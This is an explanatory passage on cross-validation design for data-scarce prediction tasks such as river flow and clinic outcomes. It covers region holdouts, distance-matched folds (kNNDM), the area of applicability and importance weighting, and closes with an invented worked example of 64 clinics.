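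Before choosing between random and strict folds, an analyst needs to know how the labeled units differ from the target units, and whether the kinds of unit missing from the labeled data are harder or easier to predict. Wang, Khodadadzadeh and Zurita-Milla (2024), in *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity*, propose a measure, from 0 to 100%, of how much the labeled and target units differ. It compares their input variables, so an analyst can calculate it without labels from the target.

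### Why analysts seldom sample the target at random

Both sides agree that a probability sample of the target would settle the matter. Gerard Heuvelink, a co-author of the 2021 paper, acknowledged in a lecture reported by ISRIC, a soil research institute, that such sampling is not always feasible, partly because of the cost. Access is another obstacle. European countries mostly restrict access to their national forest inventories, so *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* relies on whatever field plots its makers could obtain.

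Such a sample doesn't have to be large. Suppose NSE has a standard deviation of 0.30 across basins in the target country. Measuring 30 basins chosen at random would give the average NSE with a standard error of $0.30/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.05$, which is enough to tell a model that scores 0.6 from one that scores 0.4. The hydrologist would need to record the flow of those 30 rivers for long enough to calculate a score, which could take a year or more, and some of them may be hard to reach. But if she replaces the remote rivers with ones near a road, the sample loses the randomness that makes it valuable.

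### The released model trains on every unit

Another argument for k-fold is that the released model trains on all the units, so tests that remove many of them understate its accuracy. With ten random folds, this bias is slight. A strict holdout removes a whole kind of unit as well as shrinking the training set, and de Bruin and colleagues point out that models trained without a block of the map tend to be worse than the model trained on everything. If the target river is in a region that the released model trained on, the region-holdout score measures the accuracy of a different model from the one the forecaster will use.

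For a river in a region without gauges, the released model has no training data from that region, just like the models in a region holdout. The holdout then understates accuracy only because its models train on one fewer gauged region. In the earlier made-up example with ten regions of ten units, the holdout models train on nine regions and have an expected squared error of 5.46. The released model trains on all ten, and its expected squared error in an eleventh region is $5 + 4.1/10 = 5.41$. The holdout overstates the error by only about 1%, while ten random folds greatly understate it.

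The argument is stronger when there are few groups. With three regions instead of ten, the holdout trains on two and gives an error of $5 + 4.1/2 = 7.05$. The released model, trained on all three, has an error of $5 + 4.1/3 = 6.37$ in a new region, so the holdout overstates the error by 11%. Groups of very unequal size cause the same problem, for example when a test of Google's flood model holds out a well-gauged continent.

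### Extrapolation that nobody asked for

A strict holdout can also test a task that never arises. The American Southwest has gauges, so nobody needs a model of its rivers trained only on the rest of the country. When *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves* held out the region, scores there were very low, but they are a poor estimate of accuracy on an ungauged river in Arizona with gauged neighbors. Wadoux and colleagues make the same objection to spatial tests. Holding out part of a map often removes the only training examples of its climate or terrain, and the result depends on block size, which the analyst has to choose. They see no way to keep the test data far from the training data without also forcing the model to extrapolate.

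Meyer and Pebesma argue that a test should include the same prediction problems as the finished map. If the map covers places far from any measurement, the test should include extrapolation in the same proportion. Linnenbrink and colleagues describe a continuum from filling gaps to predicting a new region, with most real projects somewhere in the middle. Random folds suit projects near the gap-filling end, and region holdouts suit those near the other. For this reason, several groups now build folds in which test points are about as far from the training data as the target locations are from the measurements.

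Strict holdouts can also be too lenient. Ploton and colleagues suspected that their 44 clusters were still too small, because some test squares remained within 120 km of training squares. Holding out one known region at a time tests only for differences among the known regions. A model built from gauges in six temperate regions could score well when each region is held out in turn and still fail in a desert.

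Meyer and Pebesma recommend leaving out predictions for places that are too unlike the training data. Their *area of applicability* is the part of a map where the inputs are no further from the training data than the test units' inputs were during cross-validation. Random folds give a higher score than spatial folds, but that score applies to a smaller area. In the 2026 Amazon simulation, the cross-validation scores matched the true error better inside the area of applicability than over the whole map. A forecaster in a country without gauges may have to leave most of the map blank.

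### Seven regions are a small sample

A region-holdout score is an average over regions, and there are rarely many of them. Baygin and colleagues warn that holding out one medical center at a time gives very high uncertainty when there are few centers. Suppose that a hydrologist holds out seven regions in turn and gets these made-up NSE scores: 0.70, 0.62, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.15. The average is 0.50 and the standard deviation, $s$, is 0.18. With $G$ regions, the standard error of the average is

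$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{G}} = \frac{0.18}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.07$$

For seven values, a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors on either side of the average, so it runs from 0.33 to 0.67. If the random-basin score were 0.60, the hydrologist could not tell whether the model does much worse in new regions or no worse. Leaving out the worst region would raise the average to 0.56. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 83 regions.

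A random-basin test looks much more precise. With 531 basins and a standard deviation of 0.30 between them, the standard error would be 0.013 if the basins were independent. Ordinary k-fold also uses its data efficiently. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) proved in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that for large samples no other common resampling method has a lower variance at the same training size, because k-fold tests every observation equally often and trains on every observation equally often. The leading part of the variance doesn't depend on the number of folds. The proof assumes independent observations from one population. For a claim about new regions, the independent observations are the regions, and there are only seven of them however they are divided into folds.

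The standard error formula is approximate because the seven scores, like those of ordinary folds, are correlated. O'Connell and Speiser cite an earlier proof that no estimator of k-fold's variance is unbiased for every kind of data. The formula also assumes that the seven regions are a random draw from all the regions where people might use the model. If all seven regions are in one country, the uncertainty about a region on another continent is larger than 0.07.

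But the region-holdout score can be closer to the truth despite being noisier. Suppose the random-basin score is too high by $b$ for a new region, and the region-holdout score is right on average. The typical error, including both bias and noise, is then $\sqrt{b^2 + 0.013^2}$ for random basins and 0.07 for the region holdout, so the region holdout is the better estimate once $b$ exceeds about 0.07. In the American river experiments, the LSTM lost about 0.10 between random basins and held-out regions, and the hybrid lost 0.05 to 0.07. By this reckoning, the region holdout was the better test for the LSTM, and the two tests were about equally good for the hybrid. In the study of heart traces, holding out whole sources usually gave more variable estimates but a lower combined error from bias and variance for all four classifiers.

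The spread between regions is also useful, because a forecaster usually wants to know how the model will do in one particular new region, not just on average. If regional scores are normally distributed, the seven scores above imply that a new region's score could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.98. That range is too wide to plan with, but the forecaster should know about it, and a random-basin score of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.013 would hide it.

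Seven regions can still be enough to choose between two models, because both are tested on the same regions. Suppose the second model beats the first by 0.08, 0.05, 0.06, 0.02, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.10 in the seven regions. Its average lead is 0.06, with a standard error of only 0.01, because each region's difficulty affects both models and largely cancels in the difference between their scores. The hydrologist would have good evidence that the second model is better in unfamiliar regions, even though she could not state either model's accuracy to within 0.1.

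## How should a test be built for a data-scarce setting?

A test for a data-scarce setting should train the model on about as many units as it will have in use, and those units should be about as far from the test units as the real training units will be from the target units. An analyst can build such a test in six steps:

1. Describe the target units. List the rivers or clinics where people will use the model, with everything known about them without labels, such as location, size and climate.
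2. Count the labelled units that the target setting will have when people start using the model. The count may be zero.
3. Measure how far the target units are from the training units, in kilometers or in the values of their inputs.
4. Choose a split that reproduces both the count and the distances.
5. Tune the model inside the training part of each split, and fit every other step that learns from data there too.
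6. Report the score for each group of units, with an uncertainty range over units.

If an agency trains only on its own gauges, its test needs to match the number of those gauges. A team that brings in a global model also needs to match the number of foreign gauges.

### Matching the number of training units

A learning curve shows how accuracy changes with the number of training units. The analyst should draw many random training sets at each size and retune the model each time. Without retuning, a model may perform worse on small training sets than it could, as the LSTM did in the initial version of the American river study by Gauch and colleagues.

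The analyst should report the spread between draws as well as the average, because an agency has only one set of gauges. Funato and Sawada plotted the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of their 100 draws. HYPER's range stayed narrow until fewer than ten basins had gauges, while the LSTM's widened rapidly as gauges were removed. The spread is misleading at the largest size, 70 basins, because only 70 were available and every draw was therefore the same set.

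Random draws may also make the test too easy, because they scatter gauges across the country, while a real agency's gauges may all be on a few large rivers. The draws should imitate how the agency would choose its sites.

It also matters whether a learning curve measures sample size in units, such as villages, or in rows, such as children. Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) predicted childhood anemia from national health surveys of 68,856 children in 16 countries in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*. They drew learning curves within each country, retraining three conventional models at every sample size. Below about 200 children, all three did worse than TabPFN, a general-purpose network that takes labelled examples as input instead of training on them. In four countries, TabPFN's AUC was 0.10 to 0.15 above logistic regression's at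 the smallest sizes. With all the data, the models within a country typically differed by less than 0.05. Sample size here is the number of children drawn from a nationwide survey, so the curves suit a program that can test 200 children across a country but could be far too optimistic for one that tests 200 children in two villages.

*Reversed k-fold*, a quicker way to train on few units, trains on one fold and tests on all the others. To imitate $m$ training units with $n$ available, the analyst sets k to about $n/m$. With 87 basins and 20 expected gauges, k = 4 gives 21 or 22 training basins and 65 or 66 test basins in each round. The training sets share no basins, but there are only four, so the analyst should repeat the procedure with new shuffles.

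*Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015) tested classifiers on small datasets using what it calls inverted cross-validation, which trains on one fold and tests on the other nine. This left the ranking of the methods broadly unchanged, but on two datasets every method did worse than always predicting the most common class. The folds consisted of rows. The methods kept their settings from the ordinary test, so retuning might have helped.

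Brima and colleagues trained models on each of 16 countries alone and tested them on each of the other 15. Most of the 240 pairs had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.72. The scores were generally lower and more variable than when they trained on 15 countries and tested on the one left out. Models trained on Armenia or Jordan transferred poorly to most other countries, with some AUCs as low as 0.40 for logistic regression. Good transfer from one country to another did not guarantee good transfer back. A health ministry that plans to use one neighbor's data should therefore look at the score for that pair, not the average.

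### Holding out the data-poor units

Random draws and reversed folds change how many units the model trains on, but those units still come from the same places as the test units. If the labelled pool contains a few units like those in the target setting, the analyst can test on them. *ML framework for global river flood predictions based on the Caravan dataset* (2022) has a test set of basins in climates that are absent from the training data. A second test set contains 10% of the gauges in each climate zone that is in the training data. Comparing results on the two sets gives a rough idea of how much accuracy drops in an unfamiliar climate, although some climates are harder to predict whatever the training data.

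A test should hold out only the data that the target setting lacks. *Vernier* (2026) describes a model that learns fine-scale surface weather from station measurements. Its ordinary test held out stations that still had training stations nearby, so the developers also held out two whole ecoregions in turn, the Great Plains and the Cold Deserts. Around each region they left a 20 km strip without training stations, which is wider than the 14.4 km map squares on which the model trains. They kept the weather forecasts and terrain data for the held-out region as inputs, because these would be available when the model is used.

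They then cut each region into quarters, two for validation and two for testing. In the Great Plains, the validation quarters have 2,860 stations. If developers tune the model on those stations, the test score applies to a region with thousands of labelled stations. For a region with none, developers have to tune on stations from elsewhere.

### Folds that match the distances

If the labelled data include no data-poor units, or too few to test on, the analyst can split the labelled units so that test units are as far from training units as the target units are. Linnenbrink and colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2024, called k-fold nearest neighbour distance matching (kNNDM). It needs the coordinates of the labelled and target units.

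1. For each target place, measure the distance to the nearest labelled place. For each labelled place, measure the distance to the nearest other labelled place.
2. Use a statistical test (a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) to check whether labelled places are closer to each other than target places are to them. If not, use random folds and stop.
3. Otherwise, group the labelled places into clusters by location. Do this for about 100 different numbers of clusters, from k up to the number of labelled places.
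4. Merge each set of clusters into k folds. Line the clusters up along the direction in which the places are most spread out, and put neighboring clusters into different folds.
5. For each set of folds, measure how far each labelled place is from the nearest one in another fold. Keep the folds for which these distances best match those of the target places.

A few large clusters put neighboring places in the same fold, which makes the distances long. With many small clusters, the folds become almost random and the distances short. The algorithm looks for the best match between these extremes, and it measures the mismatch with

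$$W = \int \left|G_{\text{test}}(r) - G_{\text{target}}(r)\right| dr$$

where $G(r)$ is the share of places whose nearest training place is within distance $r$. When both lists of distances have the same length, $W$ is the average difference between them after sorting. For example, take four target places that are 10, 50, 100 and 200 km from the nearest labelled place. If random folds give distances of 5, 10, 20 and 45 km, $W$ is 70 km. If clustered folds give 12, 60, 90 and 180 km, it is 10.5 km.

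Linnenbrink and colleagues checked whether a better match gives a more accurate score. In their simulations on the Iberian Peninsula, $W$ explained 60% to 73% of the variation in the score's error. On a biomass map of Europe, it explained only 28%, probably because distance in kilometers captures less of what makes places differ across a continent.

Matching the distances can make the training sets too small. For strongly clustered samples, two folds gave the smallest $W$, but this overestimated the error because each model trained on only about half the data. Four or six folds gave better estimates, and the researchers recommend four or five for such samples. For samples spread evenly over the map, they recommend at least ten.

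The method fails when the target, such as a country without gauges, is farther from the labelled places than they are from each other. Linnenbrink and colleagues advise always plotting the two sets of distances to check that they match. The published method also uses only location, so it treats a valley and a mountaintop 5 km apart as near neighbors. An experimental version in the R package CAST uses distances between inputs instead, which would also work for hospitals or molecules. If the target area changes, the analyst has to build new folds.

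Another R package, blockCV, offers several of these designs. Its July 2026 manual, R-universe's *Package 'blockCV'*, lists spatial blocks, clusters of similar environments, existing groups, buffers and distance matching. The package also has tools that compare the separation in the folds with that in the target area.

### Finding the units to which the score does not apply

Even well-matched folds contain only the kinds of unit that have labels. The area of applicability, the part of a map similar enough to the training data for the score to hold, helps an analyst find the rest. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, calculate a dissimilarity index for each target place $u$:

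$$\text{DI}_u = \frac{\min_i d(u,i)}{\bar{d}}, \qquad d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \left(\frac{x_{a,j} - x_{b,j}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Here $x_{a,j}$ is the value of input $j$ at place $a$, and $\sigma_j$ is that input's standard deviation in the training data. The weight $w_j$ is the input's importance in the trained model, so a difference in an input the model hardly uses adds little to the distance. The index divides the distance from $a$ to the most similar training place, $i$, by the average distance between training places, $\bar{d}$. If the nearest training place is 2.46 away and the average is 2.29, the index is 1.07, so the place differs more from its closest match than training places differ from each other on average.

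The analyst calculates the index for every training place, using only training places in other cross-validation folds. The cut-off is the largest of these values, and target places with a higher index are outside the area. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) describes the current default, which first discards as outliers any values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. If the 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.10 and 0.30, the cut-off can be at most 0.60.

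Meyer and Pebesma tested the idea on simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true values. A model trained on 50 random places had a cross-validated error of 0.08. Its true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. They then trained a model on 500 places in 50 tight clusters and compared two kinds of fold:

| Folds | Cross-validated error | True error inside the area | Size of the area |
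|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.021 | 0.024 | Smaller |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.039 | 0.043 | Considerably larger |

Both scores were about right for their own areas, so an analyst who publishes a score without its area leaves out half the result.

A single similar training place is enough to bring a target place inside the area of applicability, even if that training place is an outlier. Schumacher and colleagues therefore also count the training places within the cut-off distance. In their simulations, the true error tended to be lower where this count was higher, and the count gave information that the dissimilarity index did not. Their results also show that a random sample does not guarantee good coverage. With 100 random training places, the cross-validated error was 0.05, while the true error was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 inside the area of applicability.

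The index compares only inputs, so it will be a weaker guide where the inputs predict the outcome poorly. In these simulations, the inputs determined the outcome almost completely, so most errors came from unfamiliar conditions. According to rOpenSci's *ww area of applicability*, the R package waywiser sets a slightly higher cut-off than CAST, so a report should name the package used.

### Weighting the labelled units

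Sometimes the labelled pool contains every kind of target unit, but in the wrong proportions. In that case the analyst can keep the ordinary folds and give more weight to the errors on underrepresented units. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of labelled units with inputs $x$, and $q(x)$ the density of such units in the target setting. The score from *importance-weighted cross-validation* is

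$$\hat{S}_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \frac{q(x_u)}{p(x_u)}\, \ell\big(u,\ \mathcal{A}(D \setminus F(u))\big)$$

This is the unit-level k-fold score with a weight of $q(x)/p(x)$ added. Units with inputs $x$ appear in the pool at rate $p(x)$, and the weight makes them count at the target setting's rate, $q(x)$. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that when one unit is held out at a time, this score is an unbiased estimate of the target error after training on $n-1$ units, for any model and any measure of error.

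They also simulated a problem with training inputs centered at 1 and test inputs centered at 2, and used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the training data. Weighted cross-validation led to an average test error of 0.077, close to the 0.069 from the best possible choices. Ordinary cross-validation led to 0.356.

The price of weighting is a smaller *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_u w_u\right)^2}{\sum_u w_u^2}$$

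In this example, 95 of 100 labelled river basins are wet and 5 are dry, while 19% of basins in the target country are wet and 81% are dry. Each wet basin gets a weight of 0.19/0.95 = 0.2, and each dry basin a weight of 0.81/0.05 = 16.2. The weights add up to 19 + 81 = 100, and their squares to 3.8 + 1,312.2 = 1,316. The effective sample size is 100²/1,316, or about 7.6. If scores vary between basins with a standard deviation of 0.30, weighting raises the standard error of the average from 0.03 to 0.11. Each dry basin determines 16% of the result, so one unusual basin can change it a lot.

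Such uneven weights can also lead to poor tuning. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) points out that the weights can have a very large variance, which carries over into the cross-validation score. In the experiments of *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018), tuning with the weighted score penalized complex models too strongly for most datasets.

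Weighting cannot help if the pool has no labelled units similar to those in the target setting. With no dry basins in the pool, $p(x)$ is zero for 81% of the target country, and the sum contains no errors from dry basins to weight. The weighted score would then estimate accuracy on the wet 19%, however many wet basins the analyst added. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 would hide this. Sugiyama and colleagues assume finite weights and limit their claim to regions with at least a few training examples.

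The method also assumes that the same inputs lead to the same outcomes in both settings. If patients in two countries had the same ages and symptoms, but doctors in one country recorded a diagnosis only for the sickest, every weight would be 1. The weighted score would then equal the ordinary one, and the model could still be wrong about many patients. Detecting this requires labels from the target country.

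Weighting doesn't change the training sets either. If the target setting will have 20 labelled units but each fold's model is trained on 90, the weighted score still measures the performance of a model trained on 90.

### Tuning and reporting

Tuning data should differ from training data in the same way the test data does. If the test holds out whole clinics, the tuning split should hold out whole clinics from those that remain. This is nested cross-validation with groups, and it takes a lot of computing. Baygin and colleagues give the number of model fits as $K_o(K_i|\Lambda| + 1)$, for $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ candidate settings. Five outer folds, four inner folds and 20 settings require 405 fits.

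Filling in missing values and rescaling inputs also count as learning from data. In the anemia study, 53% of the records lacked at least one input. Brima and colleagues filled the gaps with medians and most common values calculated only from the training data.

The right design still depends on how the model will be used. *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (2026) tunes its models using only the training data and holds out whole Nigerian states. Each of the five folds takes one state from each of several groups, so the test states are spread across the country, and some states always stay in training. This suits the paper's stated purpose of filling gaps between surveyed states. It would probably overestimate accuracy in a large part of the country with no survey data.

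Published uncertainty ranges often measure something other than the variation between units:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the range leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Brima and colleagues | The children in the test set, resampled 5,000 times | Differences between countries |
| *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (2026) | The training children, resampled 1,000 times with retraining | Different test children |
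| *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* | Which Sri Lankan divisions were in the test set | Divisions outside the dataset |

For a claim about new clinics, the analyst should score the model separately on each clinic and base the uncertainty range on how much those scores vary, since resampling patients gives a range that is too narrow.

Baygin and colleagues think a report should state the independent unit, the number of cases in each class, how the analyst preprocessed the data, handled missing data and selected the model, and the averaging method. Brima and colleagues followed TRIPOD-AI, a set of reporting guidelines for medical prediction models. A report on a data-scarce setting should also state the number of training units in each round, their distance from the test units, and the share of target units to which the score does not apply.

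### A worked example with 64 clinics

In this invented example, a health ministry wants to use a model in 200 clinics to predict which patients will need hospital care within a month. It has labelled records from 60 clinics in six rich countries, ten in each, and from four clinics in its own country. It is choosing between a local model, trained only on records from its own clinics, and a transferred model, trained on the foreign records with or without local data.

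The ministry starts by describing its 200 clinics. Fifty are urban and 150 are rural, and all four labelled clinics are urban. Any score from those four can therefore apply only to the 50 urban clinics.

Ordinary tenfold cross-validation over all 64 clinics would train on 57 or 58 of them. If the AUC averaged 0.85 at the foreign clinics and 0.75 at the local ones, the overall score would be (60 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.75)/64 = 0.84. The local clinics would account for only 6% of it. The ministry uses these splits instead:

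| Model | Training clinics in each round | Test clinics | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3 local | The fourth local clinic | 4 |
| Transferred, no local data | 60 foreign | All 4 local clinics | 1 |
| Transferred, with local data | 60 foreign and 3 local | The fourth local clinic | 4 |

Tuning on two or three local clinics would be very noisy, so the ministry tunes on data from the rich countries instead. For the local model, it draws three clinics from one rich country, trains on them and validates on the other seven. For the transferred model with local data, it trains on the 50 clinics of five rich countries plus three from the sixth, and validates on the sixth country's other seven. It repeats this for each country and several draws, then fixes the settings with the best average before using any local labels. For the transferred model without local data, it validates on all ten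 clinics of the sixth country.

*Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* uses a similar test design. The researchers held out every country in a region, fine-tuned the model on 50 to 5,000 samples from one of those countries, and tested it on the region's other countries. This setup fits a country that borrows a neighbor's data, but the ministry has its own.

The made-up AUCs for the four local clinics are:

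| Model | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C | Clinic D | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Transferred, no local data | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Transferred, with local data | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |

With four clinics, the interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the average. It assumes the four are a random draw from the country's urban clinics. If they are teaching hospitals that volunteered, all three averages may be too high.

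The AUC of 0.64 estimates how a model trained on three local clinics would perform at another urban clinic in the country. The released local model would train on all four clinics and would probably do slightly better. The same applies to the 0.75 for the transferred model with local data added. The 0.71 for the transferred model alone needs no such adjustment, because the ministry tested the exact model it would release. None of these estimates can be very precise with only four clinics, but the comparison between models is clearer. Adding local data raised the transferred model's AUC by 0.03 to 0.06 at every clinic, and the resulting model beat the local model by 0.09 to 0.14.

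The ministry has no score for the 150 rural clinics. It could estimate one by giving more weight to the rural clinics among the 60 foreign ones, but this assumes that the same measurements predict the same outcomes in both countries. That assumption is doubtful because the model trained abroad scored 0.71 at local urban clinics and 0.85 at foreign clinics. Part of the drop may come from differences in patients, which weighting could correct, but four clinics are too few to tell.

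The ministry can instead collect labelled records at ten randomly chosen rural clinics. If the AUC varies among them about as much as among the four urban clinics, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the standard error of the average AUC would be $0.06/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.02$. The ministry should score the transferred model on these clinics before adding any of their records to the training data.
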